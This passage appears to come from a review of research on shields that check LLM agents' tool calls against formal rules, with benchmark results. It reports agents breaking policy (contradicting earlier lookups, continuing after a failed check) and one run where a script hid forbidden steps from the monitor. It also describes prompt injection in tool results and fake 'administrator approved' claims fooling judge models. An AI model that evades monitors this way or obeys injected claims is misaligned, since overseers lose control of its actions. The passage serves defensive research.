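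The main tests ran six models on 191 tasks in four areas, including retail and air travel. A task counted as solved only if the agent completed it and complied with the manual in all five runs. With MENTOR's advice, GPT-5.4 mini improved from 34 to 61 percent on the airline tasks and from 21 to 40 percent on the retail tasks. Claude Haiku 4.5 improved from 55 to 64 percent on the airline tasks and from 23 to 26 percent on the retail tasks. On 51 banking tasks, Llama 3.1 8B improved from 0 to 76 percent.

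These figures combine compliance with task completion, so they do not show how many violations MENTOR prevented. A separate test on patient registration gives some indication. An unshielded Qwen3 8B registered a patient with data that contradicted its own earlier lookups in 68 percent of the runs that the benchmark counted as successful. None of the successful runs with MENTOR had this error.

Anand and colleagues do not report how often the shield wrongly blocks calls, but some of their results suggest that it sometimes does. In one area, the share of tasks that GPT-5.4 mini solved at least once in five runs fell from 95 to 86 percent with the shield. A mistranslated rule that blocks the correct solution to a few tasks would cause such a drop, although the drop is small enough to be chance.

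*LEANGUARD* (2026) also found that advice helps, in tests of five Qwen models on a customer-service benchmark. The agents made at least 33 forbidden calls without the shield and none with it. Task success did not change significantly when the agents received feedback, and for four of the five models it was higher than with a bare refusal. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) describes a case in which blocking itself raised task success, because the forbidden calls would have silently corrupted data and made the task impossible to complete.

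### Enforcing the rules of third-party skills

Agents also use *skills*, packages of instructions and scripts that often come with their own rules. *VIGIL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) enforces these rules by checking each call against the record of the run. For example, a rule might require the agent to validate a file before using it, in which case VIGIL checks that the file being used is the one that was validated.

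The researchers tested VIGIL on 152 recorded runs of office, operational and engineering tasks, some of which they produced with Claude Sonnet 4.6. VIGIL flagged 69 of the 72 runs with a violation and 8 of the 80 without one. Claude Opus 4.6, which judged the same runs without formal rules, caught 48 violations and raised 5 false alarms. AgentSpec caught 34 violations and raised 12 false alarms.

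Li and colleagues then checked 216 runs with published skills from companies such as NVIDIA and Databricks. VIGIL raised 44 alerts, and they confirmed 34 of them as violations. In one of these runs, the skill required the agent to stop if a program was missing or outdated, but the agent continued after the version check failed. Li and colleagues did not measure how VIGIL affects task completion. A false alarm in one compliant run out of ten could be a serious problem if each one stops a job.

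### Recovering from a violation

The shields described so far assume that a run starts in a state that satisfies the specification. In *SiLR*, Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) study agents that have to repair a simulated power grid in which some lines are already overloaded. A shield that requires full safety after every action can make the repair impossible. If a repair takes three actions, the grid is still overloaded after the first, so the shield rejects that action.

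SiLR tries each proposed action on a copy of the simulator and accepts it if it makes nothing worse. Let S be the set of overloaded lines and σᵢ the amount by which line i is overloaded. An action has to satisfy two conditions:

- S after the action contains no line that was not in S before.
- For every line i in S before the action, σᵢ after ≤ max(1.05 · σᵢ before, σᵢ before + 0.001).

The second condition lets an overload grow by at most 5 percent per action, apart from a tiny allowance for numerical error.

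A simpler shield that limited only the total overload could miss a dangerous change. If two lines are each overloaded by 10 and an action changes the overloads to 19 and 0.1, the total falls from 20 to 19.1 while one overload almost doubles. Zhou and colleagues prove that no single score can replace the line-by-line comparison.

They tested four acceptance rules with Qwen3-14B in 24 scenarios, each of which required several actions, with five runs per scenario:

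| An action passes if | Runs that recovered |
|---|---|
| no overload remains | 0 of 120 |
| the total overload grows by at most 5% | 96 of 120 |
| no new line becomes overloaded | 113 of 120 |
| it meets both of SiLR's conditions | 120 of 120 |

In a smaller test, the agent recovered in 1 of 21 runs without a shield and in all 21 with SiLR. Rejections helped because the agent could then propose something else, with up to three proposals per step. The limit on the total overload often allowed an early improvement that led to a state where the agent made no further progress.

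The researchers also checked 42,410 unsafe actions in grids with both voltage problems and overloaded lines. SiLR accepted none of them, while a rule that only forbids new violations accepted 63 percent. SiLR still permitted a sequence of actions that led to full recovery in all 689 such grid states they examined. Three other models also recovered in every run on a smaller set of grid scenarios. In a simulation of batteries in buildings, each of the four models recovered in 10 to 15 of 15 runs.

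The increases that SiLR tolerates can compound, so eight increases of 5 percent make an overload 48 percent larger. The guarantee also requires the simulator to predict the effect of each action correctly. This held exactly in the tests, where the simulator also served as the plant.

### Where the formal guarantee ends

A proof about a tool-call shield covers the formal rules, which may differ from the written rules they were translated from. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies, reports that over 90 percent of the temporal-logic formulas that language models write have valid syntax, but that no study achieved an error rate below 10 percent for their meaning in open-ended tasks. One of VIGIL's false alarms came from such an error. A skill restricted bulk changes to a calendar, but the translating model left out the word "bulk", so VIGIL flagged a change to a single appointment.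 A rule that is too narrow would be worse, because the shield would permit forbidden calls without any alarm.

To look for translation errors, Anand and colleagues have one model translate the manual while another writes example runs and labels them as compliant or not. The models revise their work where the translation and the labels disagree. In *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026) translate a rule into logic, back into English and into logic again, and a solver checks whether the two formulas are equivalent. Equivalence is evidence of a correct translation, but both formulas could reflect the same misunderstanding of the rule. *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (2026) notes that formal systems guarantee that a proof is valid, but not that the translation is faithful.

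*Tether* (2026) checks the finished policy instead. It proves that no sequence of calls permitted by a 24-rule policy can violate any of seven safety properties. A language model helps write the proofs, and the proof checker Lean verifies them. A person still has to confirm that the seven properties express what the policy is meant to achieve.

Some rules also depend on facts that a program can't read from a call, such as whether an email contains personal data. MENTOR uses a language model to label free-text results, and its performance depends heavily on the labels. In one area, a Qwen3 8B agent succeeded in all three runs on 80 percent of tasks when GPT-4.1 supplied the labels, but on only 5 percent when Qwen3 8B supplied them. Without a shield, the agent succeeded on 33 percent under a harder test that required success in all of five runs. A shield with a poor labeller can therefore make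 an agent complete fewer tasks than it would without one.

If a model judges whether a tool call is harmful, the designer has to trade missed violations against wrong rejections. Ray calibrated such judges on 132 instructions, 35 of them harmful. With a limit of 10 percent on missed violations, Gemma 2 9B missed 1 percent but blocked 78 percent of the harmless instructions, partly because a threshold calibrated on so few harmful examples has to be cautious. Adding a short claim that an administrator had approved the action also misled 8 of 11 judges, raising their share of missed violations by 20 to 60 percentage points.

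Ray then had judges screen the calls of a working agent that faced malicious instructions hidden in tool results. Over 949 runs, one judge reduced successful attacks from 45 to 4, but it blocked 78 percent of calls, and task success fell from 25 to 18 percent. Another blocked only 12 percent of calls and hardly affected task success, but 30 attacks still succeeded. In a paired comparison of 389 runs, 22 attacks that had failed without the second judge succeeded with it. Because rejections change the rest of the run, a judge's error rate on recorded calls cannot predict how well it will protect a working agent.

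A shield can only check what appears as a tool call. VIGIL missed a violation in one run where the agent called a script that created an unencrypted archive and then deleted the original file. The policy required an integrity check between the two steps, but both happened inside the script, so VIGIL's record contained only one harmless-looking call.
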